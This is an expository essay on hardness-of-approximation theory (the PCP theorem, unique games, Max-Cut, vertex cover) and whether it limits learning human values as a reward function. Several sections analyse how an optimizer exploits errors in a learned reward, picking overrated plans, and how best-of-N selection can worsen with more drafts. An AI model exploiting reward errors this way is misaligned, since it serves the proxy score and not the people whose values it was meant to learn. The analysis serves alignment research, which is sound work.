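# Hardness of Approximation and Nearly Correct Value Learning

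## Learned rewards, tolerance and gap problems

Hardness of approximation is a branch of computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. Its theorems identify problems for which no fast general method can find even a rough answer, on the standard assumption that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. In value learning, an approach to AI alignment, developers who cannot write down what they want from an AI system have the system infer it from human choices, ratings or behaviour, and then act on what it inferred. Because the inference is never exact, value learning is a kind of approximation, and it is reasonable to ask whether these theorems limit it.

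Value learning usually means learning a reward function, which assigns each outcome or plan a number, with higher numbers for better ones. The true reward represents what people value. The learned reward is the estimate that the AI system optimizes, and the tolerance is how far that estimate may be from the true reward under a stated measure of distance. Can developers learn a reward function to within a given tolerance with a feasible amount of human effort and computing time? If they can, is the learned reward safe to optimize?

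### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it much easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to score one on an absolute scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. They trained one neural network to fit a reward function to the answers while training another to act in ways that scored highly on that function. The contractors then compared new clips of the second network's behaviour, and the training continued. Most tasks could be learned with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time each. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version now standard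 for language models, in which people compare two written responses to the same prompt.

To get from choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If plan A has reward r(A) and plan B has reward r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap in Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The developer fits the reward function by searching for the one that makes people's actual choices most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a plan, this search is logistic regression on the feature differences.

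The formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every plan leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine the zero point. Developers set it by convention, for instance by making the average reward zero.

If the model's assumptions hold, more data brings a better fit. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives a bound for the case where the developer chooses among N candidate reward functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of squared errors in the fitted reward differences over all comparisons in the data stays below a constant times log(N/δ), however many comparisons there are. The bound on the average squared error is therefore inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The result assumes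 that the best-fitting candidate has been found and does not cover the computing time needed to find it.

The "true reward" is an idealization. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways in which real people depart from it: their preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and on complicated questions can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no reward function can reproduce. Each annotator may also have their own reward function, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, and the fitted reward matches only the group's choice frequencies. Suppose 73% of annotators always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. The fit gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, the same result as for a single person who wavers between them and picks A 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons yield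 a score that depends on who took part and on the aggregation rule implicit in the fitting method, rather than a neutral "human preference". The theorems about error and regret described here assume one true reward, which makes the learning problem easier than it is in practice.

### Uniform error, average error and regret

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. The uniform error is the largest gap |r̂ − r| over all plans. The average error is the expected gap over plans drawn from a given distribution, and it depends on that distribution. Regret is the true reward of the best plan minus the true reward of the plan that r̂ ranks highest. Exact definitions vary between papers. For example, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) average the squared gap over responses that a language model produces before any optimization against the reward.

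Suppose there are a million plans with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the best plan has a true reward of 1. The learned reward is exact on every plan except one, which has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1.01.

Over plans drawn uniformly at random, the average error is 1.01 divided by a million, or about one in a million. But an optimizer that compares all the plans picks the one with the highest score, which is the worthless one, so the regret is 1, the whole range. Measuring the uniform error, which is 1.01, would have shown the problem. Regret can never exceed twice the uniform error, so a small uniform error would have ruled this outcome out. Average error doesn't show the problem because it depends on how plans are drawn. The developer measured it over random plans, but the system acts on the plan it selects, where the error is 1.01.

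How hard the system searches also matters. An optimizer that looks at a thousand randomly chosen plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one.

Somebody planted the error in that example, but comparison data can produce the same kind of failure without anyone planting one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows this with four plans, one for each combination of a harmful feature, which lowers the true reward by 1, and a helpful feature, which raises it by 0.1. The best plan has only the helpful feature. All but one of the comparisons are between the plan with both features and the plan with only the harmful one. The remaining comparison is between the plan with only the harmful feature and the plan with neither. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people get that comparison wrong about 27% of the time.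 When they do, the fit treats the harmful feature as a benefit and ranks top a plan that is at least 1 worse than the best. More comparisons of the common pair do not help, because both plans have the harmful feature and so choices between them carry no information about its value. As the dataset grows, the error averaged over the data shrinks towards zero, but the expected regret stays at 0.1 or more.

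The problem there was coverage, meaning how well the data represent the plans that matter for the decision. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyzes the step from error to regret. Its guarantee for a system that takes the top-scoring plan requires coverage of all the plans the system might pick. A pessimistic rule, which marks down plans with little data behind them, needs coverage only of a good plan to compare with. But to set the markdown, the developer needs an advance bound on how far the candidate reward functions can be from the truth, and the safe worst-case bound may be too crude to use.

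Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing among a model's responses, there is some combination of true and learned reward on which the method loses at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). Here ε² is the average squared error of the learned reward, and C is a coverage number that grows as good responses become rarer in the model's ordinary output. If only one of a million equally likely plans is best, C is a million. Any method can then lose about 0.25 when ε² is one in a million, however much computation it uses. This is because a system that distrusts the plan with the surprising top score does well if that score is a mistake, but throws away the best plan if the score is correct.

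### NP-hardness and gap problems

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast methods can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* gives the example of packing a car boot, which may take many attempts, although it is easy to see whether everything fit. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for any one NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and P would equal NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

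Even when finding the best solution to a problem is NP-hard, an efficient method may still find a good one. The approximation ratio is the value that a method guarantees on every input, divided by the best possible value. (Some authors invert the fraction for problems where more is better.) Suppose a building manager wants to place as few cameras as possible at junctions so that every corridor has a camera on at least one end. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but a simple routine picks any uncovered corridor, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every corridor is covered. This never uses more than twice the minimum, because any valid layout needs a separate camera for each corridor the routine picks.

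A standard hardness proof is not enough to show that no such compromise exists for a problem. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Trevisan, 2004) explains why using the independent set problem, which is like choosing as many jobs as possible from a list without choosing two that clash. The classical proof turns a hard logical puzzle into a list of jobs, where k jobs fit together if the puzzle has a solution and at most k − 1 do otherwise. On these lists, k − 1 jobs that fit together are easy to find, so the only difficulty is in getting the last job.

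A gap problem spreads the difficulty out. Its instances come with a promise that the best solution is either very good or poor, with nothing in between, and the task is only to tell which. Take puzzles made of many constraints, where either some solution satisfies at least 99% of them or no solution satisfies more than 1%. Suppose that telling these apart is NP-hard. Then no fast method can have an approximation ratio of one half, unless P equals NP:

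1. Assume that such a method exists, and run it on a puzzle from the gap problem.
2. If the puzzle is a good one, the method returns a solution that satisfies at least half of 99%, or 49.5%, of the constraints. If the puzzle is a poor one, nothing the method returns can satisfy more than 1%.
3. Count the satisfied constraints. The count shows at once which sort of puzzle it was, so the method has quickly solved an NP-hard problem.

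The steps that exclude a ratio of one half also exclude every ratio above 1/99. In general, a gap between a high value c and a low value s excludes every ratio above s/c. The argument requires gap problems that are NP-hard, which both the PCP theorem of 1992 and the Unique Games theorem provide. Subhash Khot conjectured the latter in 2002, and OpenAI proved it with an AI system in October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean.

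### Learning, finding and certifying

"Approximate" means different things in reward learning and hardness of approximation. In reward learning, the tolerance is a distance between the learned reward function and the true one. The gap argument uses a single, exactly known function, and the ratio compares the values of two solutions under it. Arguments about whether hardness of approximation dooms value learning often switch between these meanings, so it helps to identify which task each claim concerns.

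Reward learning infers a reward function from human choices, and planning uses that function to find a good plan. Either step can be hard while the other is trivial. In the job-selection problem, the reward is the number of jobs chosen, so learning it requires no human feedback, yet Trevisan reports that guaranteeing even half the maximum is NP-hard. In the four-plan example of Zhu and colleagues, the failure comes entirely from reward learning, since finding the top-scoring plan only requires comparing four numbers.

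A million plans is also a small number to search. Twenty yes-or-no decisions already generate that many combinations, and 300 generate more than 10⁹⁰, so a system that plans in any detail cannot check every plan. The hardness of finding good plans then limits how well the system can do by any reward, learned or true. This limit need not make the system more dangerous, because a search too weak to find the best plan may also be too weak to find the one badly overrated plan.

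The remaining task is certifying that a learned reward, or the system trained on it, is acceptable. One overrated plan is enough to show that a reward function fails, but showing that it passes requires ruling out all such plans, and there may be no short way to do that. In the million-plan example, an auditor who checks 10,000 plans at random will miss the bad one 99 times in 100. The auditor could instead wait for the system to propose a plan and check only that one, which would catch the error at the first attempt, provided that the auditor can judge the plan's true value.

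Checking proposals one at a time does not show how much optimization a learned reward can tolerate in general. Huang and colleagues study best-of-N selection, in which a language model drafts N responses and the one with the highest learned reward is returned. They prove that beyond some value of N, more drafts can make the chosen response worse, and they warn that in practice developers may be unable to tell what that value is, especially for each prompt.

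## What the PCP theorem and the Unique Games theorem prove

Before the 1990s, many computer scientists expected approximate answers to be much easier to compute than exact ones. The complexity theorist Sanjeev Arora told the Simons Foundation that there seemed to be so many different things one could try. The PCP theorem of 1992 ended that expectation for some problems by proving that the gap problem used in the gap argument is NP-hard.

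### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". Suppose someone claims that a long list of constraints has a solution. The obvious proof is the solution itself, but a checker has to read all of it to be sure. If the claim is false, the proposed solution might still break only one constraint in a million, and a checker who tests a few constraints at random will almost certainly miss it.

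The PCP theorem shows that proofs can be written in a different format, in which any purported proof of a false statement has errors almost everywhere. For every problem in NP, there is a fast checking program that reads only q bits of the proof, where q is a constant that doesn't depend on the statement's length. Given a statement of length n, the program tosses a number of coins proportional to log n, uses the results to choose which q bits to read, and then accepts or rejects. If the statement is true, some proof makes the program accept every time. If the statement is false, the program rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent runs read 20q bits in total, and the probability that they all accept a false statement is less than one in a million.

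The gap form of the PCP theorem is about 3-SAT, which *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) calls the prototypical NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three terms joined by "or", such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The gap form is the result that, for some constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment breaks at least a fraction ε of the clauses.

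Each form implies the other. Given the gap form, a checker can translate the statement into a formula with the gap and treat the proof as an assignment to the formula's variables. It picks a random clause, which takes about log n coin tosses, and reads the three bits assigned to that clause's variables. If the statement is true, some assignment always passes. If it is false, every assignment fails each test with probability at least ε, so a constant number of repetitions raises the chance of rejection to at least 1/2. When ε is 1%, 69 repetitions are enough, and the checker reads at most 207 bits.

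To get the gap form from a checker:

1. Make one variable for each bit of the proof. Because the checker tosses only about log n coins, the number of possible coin results is a fixed power of n, and a fast method can list them all.
2. For each coin result, the checker's decision depends on q bits. Write the condition for acceptance as three-term clauses, using some extra variables. This takes at most q · 2^q clauses.
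3. If the statement is true, the good proof satisfies every clause. If it is false, any assignment amounts to a proof that the checker rejects on at least half of the coin results, and each rejection means at least one broken clause. At least a fraction 1/(2q · 2^q) of all clauses therefore break.

With q = 10 this fraction is one in 20,480. That is small, but it does not shrink as the formulas grow.

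### Gap amplification

The original proof of the PCP theorem is hard to follow. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, admits to having given up on fully understanding it, and calls Irit Dinur's later combinatorial proof the most famous case of a better version. Dinur starts from an ordinary NP-hard problem about a network in which every node needs a label and every edge has a rule about the labels at its two ends. Either some labelling obeys all m rules or every labelling breaks at least one, so the initial gap is only 1/m. Each round of the construction roughly doubles the gap and multiplies the size of the network by a constant. Reaching a constant gap takes about log m rounds (about 20 for a million rules), so the final network is larger than the first by at most a fixed power of m.

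Each round begins by adding edges that connect the network well, while keeping the number of edges at each node bounded. The construction then replaces single edges with walks of several steps. Each node's new label contains a proposed label for every nearby node, and each new rule checks all the old rules along one walk. A walk crosses many edges, so it is more likely than a single edge to include a broken rule, and the good connections prevent the broken rules from being concentrated where most walks miss them. The new labels are enormous, so the last part of the round encodes them in labels of the original size and tests the encoding with a small, fixed set of rules. The encoding reduces the gap, but long enough walks increase it by more. If some labelling obeys every rule at the start, some labelling still does after each round.

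### When a random guess is the best possible

In the late 1990s Johan Håstad found the exact size of the gap for several problems. In 3-SAT with three different variables in each clause, an assignment chosen by coin flips satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its terms are false, which has probability 1/8. A simple routine guarantees at least that fraction by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher average if the remaining variables are set by coin flips. Håstad proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses. So unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee satisfying 88% of the clauses, even when some assignment satisfies all of them.

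Håstad's result on linear equations is starker. Each equation fixes whether the sum of three variables, all 0 or 1, is even or odd. Setting the variables by coin flips satisfies half of such equations on average. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) restates Håstad's theorem that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which none satisfies more than 1/2 + ε. Unless P equals NP, then, no fast method can guarantee satisfying 51% of the equations, even when 99% are known to be jointly satisfiable. If all the equations are jointly satisfiable, school algebra solves the system quickly by adding equations to eliminate variables. This method fails when a few equations are false, because a false equation can make every sum that includes it false.

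The linear-equation result almost gives the 3-SAT threshold. An equation in three variables rules out four of the eight possible combinations of values, so it can be replaced by four clauses that each exclude one of them. An assignment that violates the equation breaks exactly one of these clauses. When half of the equations fail, one eighth of the clauses fail and 7/8 are satisfied. This shows hardness for formulas that are 99% satisfiable, and Håstad used a further argument to extend it to fully satisfiable ones.

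Beating a random guess can therefore be NP-hard even when a nearly perfect solution exists, but it is not always hard. In Max-Cut, the task is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A random split cuts half the edges on average, but a fast method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1994 guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum. Complexity theorists had used the PCP theorem to prove NP-hardness only for ratios above 16/17 (about 0.941). For vertex cover, the camera-placing problem, the simple routine guarantees at most twice the minimum, and by 2018 they had proved NP-hardness only for factors below √2 (about 1.41). Nobody knew whether better methods or better hardness proofs would close these gaps.

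### Unique games

In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a graduate student at Princeton, proposed a new starting point for hardness proofs. Complexity theorists already had a hardness result with a very wide gap for networks with rules on their edges. As Fei and colleagues explain, the PCP theorem and a theorem of Ran Raz together imply that, for any ε > 0 and a large enough set of labels, it is NP-hard to tell networks in which some labelling obeys every rule from networks in which no labelling obeys more than a fraction ε of the rules. In those networks, one label at one end of an edge may be compatible with several at the other. Khot asked what happens if each label is compatible with only one label at the other end.

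In a unique game, the label at either end of an edge determines the label at the other. In the formal definition given in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), each edge (u, v) carries a one-to-one map π from the set of labels to itself, and a labelling σ satisfies the edge if σ(u) = π(σ(v)). The value of the game is the largest fraction of edges that any labelling satisfies.

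A small example has three clocks, A, B and C, each set to a whole hour. The clocks are the nodes and the 12 hours are the labels. Three rules say that B is three hours ahead of A, C is four hours ahead of B, and C is eight hours ahead of A. If A shows 12, the first two rules require B to show 3 and C to show 7, but the last rule requires C to show 8. Starting A at any other hour gives the same contradiction, so the best labelling satisfies two of the three rules, and the value of the game is 2/3. If the last rule instead put C seven hours ahead of A, any starting hour would allow all three rules to be satisfied, and the value would be 1.

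Lipton (2010) explains in *Unique Games* why an instance with value 1 is easy to solve. An algorithm can label any node and follow the rules, which then determine the label of every other node in the connected network. If a contradiction appears, it starts again with another label for the first node. With k labels, this takes at most k passes through the network.

That method breaks down when only 99% of the rules are consistent. Suppose that someone takes a large consistent network and alters 1% of the rules at random. A path of 100 edges then avoids every altered rule with probability 37%, and a path of 500 edges with probability below 1%. Labels worked out far from the starting node are mostly unreliable. A contradiction around a loop shows that at least one rule on the loop is wrong, but not which one. This explains only why one method fails, while Khot's conjecture covers every fast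 method:

For every ε > 0, there is a k such that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games with k labels and value at least 1 − ε from those with k labels and value at most ε.

Setting ε to 1% gives the gap of 99% against 1% from the earlier example. The number of labels has to grow as ε shrinks, because with k labels, a random assignment satisfies 1/k of the rules on average. A game with value at most 1% therefore needs at least 100 labels.

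### Max-Cut, vertex cover and Raghavendra's theorem

Khot's adviser, Arora, thought the conjecture worth writing up but probably not important enough for the best conferences. Researchers soon used it to show which methods were the best possible for several well-known problems, provided the conjecture is true. Khot and Oded Regev showed in 2003 that, under this assumption, approximating vertex cover within any factor below 2 is NP-hard. In 2005 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed, under the same assumption, that approximating Max-Cut to any ratio above 0.878 is NP-hard. The Simons Foundation reports that most computer scientists had thought this odd number was a by-product of Goemans and Williamson's geometric analysis, and had expected someone to find a better method.

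The number 0.878 comes from Goemans and Williamson's method, which places an arrow of length 1 at each node, with all the arrows starting from one point in a space of many dimensions. Each edge scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the arrows at its ends. Opposite arrows score 1 and identical arrows score 0, so every ordinary cut corresponds to an arrangement of arrows with the same total. The best total over all arrangements is therefore at least as large as the best cut. Finding that total is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization over arrows that can be solved quickly to any desired precision. The method then slices the space in half at random through the starting point and groups the nodes by side. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the edge's score is lowest at an angle of about 134°, where the probability is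 0.744 and the score is 0.847, giving a ratio of 0.878.

The hardness proof arrives at the same angle. It replaces each node of a unique game with a group of 2^k new nodes, one for every string of k bits, and each position in the string stands for a label. Edges join strings that differ in about 84.5% of their positions. Splitting the strings by the bit in a single position cuts about 84.5% of these edges, and the chosen position gives the original node a label. A split in which no single position has much influence, such as a majority vote of the bits, cuts at most about 74.2%. Any cut that does clearly better must depend heavily on a few positions, which can be used to recover labels for the unique game. The proof needs uniqueness because the one-to-one rule on an edge matches each position at one node with exactly one position at its neighbour, so a good labelling becomes a consistent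 set of splits.

In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra generalized this to all constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, each constraint involves a fixed number of variables, each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. He gave one standard semidefinite program and a way to turn the arrows in its solution back into values. If Khot's conjecture is true, no fast method can improve on the resulting approximation ratio by any fixed amount for any of these problems. Algebra can quickly solve linear equations that are all satisfiable at once, but this is consistent with Raghavendra's result because it does not improve the guarantee for systems that are only 99% satisfiable.

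| Problem | Random guess | Best fast guarantee | NP-hard to beat before September 2026 | NP-hard to beat now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Linear equations in three variables | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Max-Cut | 1/2 | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| Vertex cover (multiple of the minimum) | – | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

### The proofs of 2026

Researchers disagreed for years about whether the conjecture was true. Lipton expressed doubts in 2010, shortly after Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that takes roughly 2^(n^c) steps, where c is below 1. That is much faster than trying every labelling, but still slower than polynomial time. The strongest evidence for the conjecture came from Khot, Minzer, Dinur, Kindler and Muli Safra, who completed a proof in 2018 that it is NP-hard to tell unique games with value at least 1/2 from those with value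 at most ε.

In September 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI had a Unique Games proof, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) recounts. That month Dor Minzer, a professor at MIT, and his doctoral students Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang rushed out a result on 4-to-1 games. In these games, the label at one end of an edge determines the label at the other, and each label at the second end is compatible with four at the first. Fei and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, given enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell 4-to-1 games with value exactly 1 from those with value at most ε.

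Starting from value exactly 1 matters for problems whose solutions have to be perfect, such as graph colouring, where the two ends of every edge must have different colours. The 4-to-1 theorem implies that even if three colours are enough for a graph, finding a valid colouring with any fixed number of colours, say a thousand, is NP-hard. This was previously known only for up to five colours.

OpenAI released its proof of Khot's conjecture on 6 October 2026, among 722 manuscripts on 372 problem families. Lance Fortnow quotes the theorem in his guide to the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026): for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a fast translation turns 3-SAT formulas into unique games with a fixed set of labels. Satisfiable formulas become games with value at least 1 − ε, and unsatisfiable ones become games with value at most δ. Xie (2026) reports in *What the Machine Invented* that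 the 475 files of the proof's Lean version also cover a proof of the PCP theorem in Dinur's style and Håstad's theorem on linear equations. The conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a question about semidefinite programs.

Separate papers in the release start from established PCP results and prove directly that it is NP-hard to approximate Max-Cut within a factor above 0.878 or vertex cover within a factor below 2. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who also lists direct proofs for all constraint satisfaction problems. These results do not depend on the proof of Khot's conjecture. With that proof, every hardness result that complexity theorists had proved by assuming the conjecture now holds unless P equals NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that nothing in the release brings a resolution of P versus NP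 any closer.

Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the argument builds a completely new code with a noise test, unlike the codes of earlier hardness proofs. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a clearer version and got one. Gasarch expects people to write enlightening accounts of the proofs eventually, but thinks it will take time.

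### Hard instances, growing sizes and missing information

NP-hardness is a worst-case property, so it rules out fast methods that succeed on every instance, but not methods that fail only on rare or contrived ones. Lipton describes a fast method for unique games on especially well-connected networks, and readers of his post pointed out that sparse networks are easy too. Any connected network contains a tree that reaches all n nodes through n − 1 edges. A tree has no loops, so all its rules can be satisfied at once. If the network has 2n edges, this satisfies about half of them, so the value can't be as low as 1%.

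The theorems also concern families of instances that grow without limit, so they do not show that any particular instance is hard. A network with 30 nodes has about 537 million possible splits, and an ordinary computer can try them all. The hardness proof for unique games may take effect only at enormous sizes. Xie notes that in OpenAI's translation from 3-SAT, the size of the game is a fixed power of the size of the formula, but that this power grows like a tower of exponentials as one of the proof's parameters shrinks. This is how the theorem is compatible with the method of Arora, Barak and Steurer. NP-hardness also does not determine how much slower than "fast" the best method must be, and the estimate for 3-SAT itself fell in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

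Finally, these problems are hard only because of the computation they require. Every clause, equation or rule is written out in the input, and a computer with unlimited time could find the best solution to any instance by trying every possibility. In the four-plan example of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the computation is trivial, but the data lack information that no amount of computing time can supply. The PCP theorem and the Unique Games theorem do not address problems caused by missing information.

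## The view that value learning inherits this hardness

By early 2015, a LessWrong user who writes as 27chaos had suggested that Khot's conjecture, which was still open, was bad news for AI alignment. The post was titled *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, where FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for an AI system that reliably acts in people's interests. 27chaos, who is not a computer scientist, had read the Simons Foundation article on the conjecture and worried about its example of the gap between 99% and 1%.

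27chaos wrote that human values are numerous, ambiguous and even contradictory, and that even an enormously powerful AI could not satisfy them all because matter and energy are limited. On this view, the values act like the rules in a network that no labelling can fully obey, and we may be unable to tell a future that meets 99% of them from one that meets 1%. 27chaos did not conclude that friendly AI is impossible, and accepted that some instances are easy and that people can judge a machine by rules of thumb. But 27chaos thought the conjecture showed that even the best rules of thumb are limited.

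As a numbered argument, this becomes:

1. Values conflict and resources are limited, so no future satisfies every human value.
2. The best future is therefore the one that satisfies as many values as possible, which makes finding it a constraint satisfaction problem.
3. That problem is "essentially isomorphic" to a unique game. (27chaos asserts this step and gives no reduction.)
4. It is NP-hard to tell unique games with value at least 99% from those with value at most 1%.
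5. So no fast method can be relied on to find a future that satisfies even a modest share of human values, including when a nearly perfect future exists.

In 2015, step 4 was a conjecture, and one commenter saw no compelling support for it. The 2026 proof removes that objection, so the argument now depends on step 3.

### From conflicting values to a unique game

Conflict alone does not make a problem hard. If five friends want to watch five different films, at most one of them can get their wish, but finding the best choice is easy. A unique game also needs one-to-one rules between pairs of variables, and few values have that form. For example, the wish that nobody go hungry depends on many decisions at once, and there are many ways to fulfil it.

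Step 2 is more plausible. The complexity theorist Avi Wigderson told the Simons Foundation that almost all problems in all disciplines have versions that look like constraint satisfaction. But fast methods can guarantee much better results for some of these problems than for others. If satisfying human values resembled Max-Cut rather than a unique game, a fast method could guarantee about 87.8% of the achievable value.

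Even if someone found a convincing way to write human values as a unique game, that would not prove step 3, because the translation would run in the wrong direction. We can write the addition of two numbers as a 3-SAT formula, but addition is still easy. To show that satisfying human values is NP-hard, someone would have to translate every instance of a known hard problem into a problem about values.

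### Replies in the thread

One commenter compared the post to a familiar misuse of Rice's theorem. This theorem of 1953 shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Some people infer that nobody can build an AI and prove it friendly. The commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, nobody could write a program that provably halts, which is quite easy. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the similar example that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models, but propose building provably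 aligned ones by combining operations already proved to be aligned.

The reply works better for programs than for values, because a programmer can choose to write a program that is easy to analyze, but nobody can choose what people value. If the actual problem were hard, it would not help that other problems of the same kind are easy. The comparison with Rice's theorem therefore shows that step 5 does not follow from the hardness of a class, but not how hard the actual problem is.

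Another commenter objected to step 3 directly, saying that 27chaos had given no reason to believe that satisfying human values belongs to one of the hard classes. The commenter also saw no reason to expect a worst case, since nobody chose human values to make the problem difficult. 27chaos agreed about worst cases but asked how likely a best case was, and said the post was meant to raise a potential difficulty for someone to look into.

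One reader argued that physics is local, so networks that describe real situations have few connections per node and other regularities that an algorithm can exploit. Another replied that circuit-board and chip design are also local in this sense, and that hard instances occur there in practice.

Other readers pointed to human achievements such as engines, novels and operating systems, all of which have to meet many constraints. 27chaos replied that people rarely optimize and instead build up standards for what is good enough, which evolution has had a long time to refine and which a new AI would not start with. 27chaos added that it is easier to assess whether an operating system is fast than whether a universe is "just", and thought that people comparing the futures two AIs had produced would struggle to say which AI had done better unless one had failed spectacularly.

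### Which task would be hard

That last answer is about certifying an outcome, whereas the Unique Games theorem is about telling whether a good outcome exists. If values really were the rules of a unique game, counting the rules each future met would be enough to tell one that met 99% of them from one that met 1%. People may well be unable to judge whether a universe is just, but the reason would not be the hardness that the theorem describes.

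The theorem also doesn't concern learning, because a unique game comes with all its rules written out. A commenter who tried to clarify the post read it as saying that the constraints may be hard to satisfy even if they aren't hard to write down. So the post's argument is mostly about finding a good future. If it succeeded, it would apply equally to an AI system that had the exact true reward, and a better learned reward would not help. 27chaos's remark that values are ambiguous does concern learning, but none of the numbered steps depends on it.

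### What a valid argument needs

An argument that value learning is hard to approximate needs a precisely described input, a stated tolerance and a reduction from a known hard problem. The input could be a list of comparisons between plans with known features. The tolerance could require the method to find a reward function that agrees with 51% of the comparisons whenever some reward function agrees with 99%. The reduction could then turn Håstad's linear equations into lists of comparisons with that gap. Complexity theorists have reductions of this form for some problems of fitting rules to data.

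In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) treats finding a good outcome as a computational problem with a defined input and output. For example, a diner at a salad bar can tell how good any combination of ingredients would taste and wants the best one. Rating the ingredients separately does not work, because two delicious ones may be disgusting together. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining one per second would take about 34 years. Stenseke classifies the problem as NP-hard, finds similar difficulties in several ethical theories, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

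The word "perfect" matters because Stenseke mainly studies exact solutions and notes that many such problems have fast approximate ones. The difficulty also depends on how the tastes are given. A list of every salad's taste would have over a billion entries, but one pass through it finds the best salad, which is fast for an input of that length. If the diner has to taste each salad, the obstacle is missing information. NP-hardness applies when a short description, such as a formula, determines all the tastes.

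Iris van Rooij and colleagues came closer to value learning in 2024, when they claimed to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. In their argument, the input is a source of examples, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The tolerance is generous, since the learner only has to do slightly better than chance. The reduction starts from the gap problem of distinguishing data that some short, fast program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts appreciably better than a coin flip.

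*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a flaw in the proof. The reduction produces arbitrary data and doesn't show that human behaviour could generate it. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, leaves the proof unchanged, yet neural networks have learned to label those photographs. The proof would even imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable. Guerzhoy claims only that a proof of hardness would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", not that learning human-like behaviour is easy. A reduction about value learning has the same problem. It has to produce values that people could hold and choices that they could make, which requires a mathematical description of both.

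### The verification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether any procedure can certify that an AI system is aligned on every input. The definition of alignment is fixed in advance, so the task doesn't require learning values. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time is at most a fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal's trilemma is that no verifier can have all three properties.

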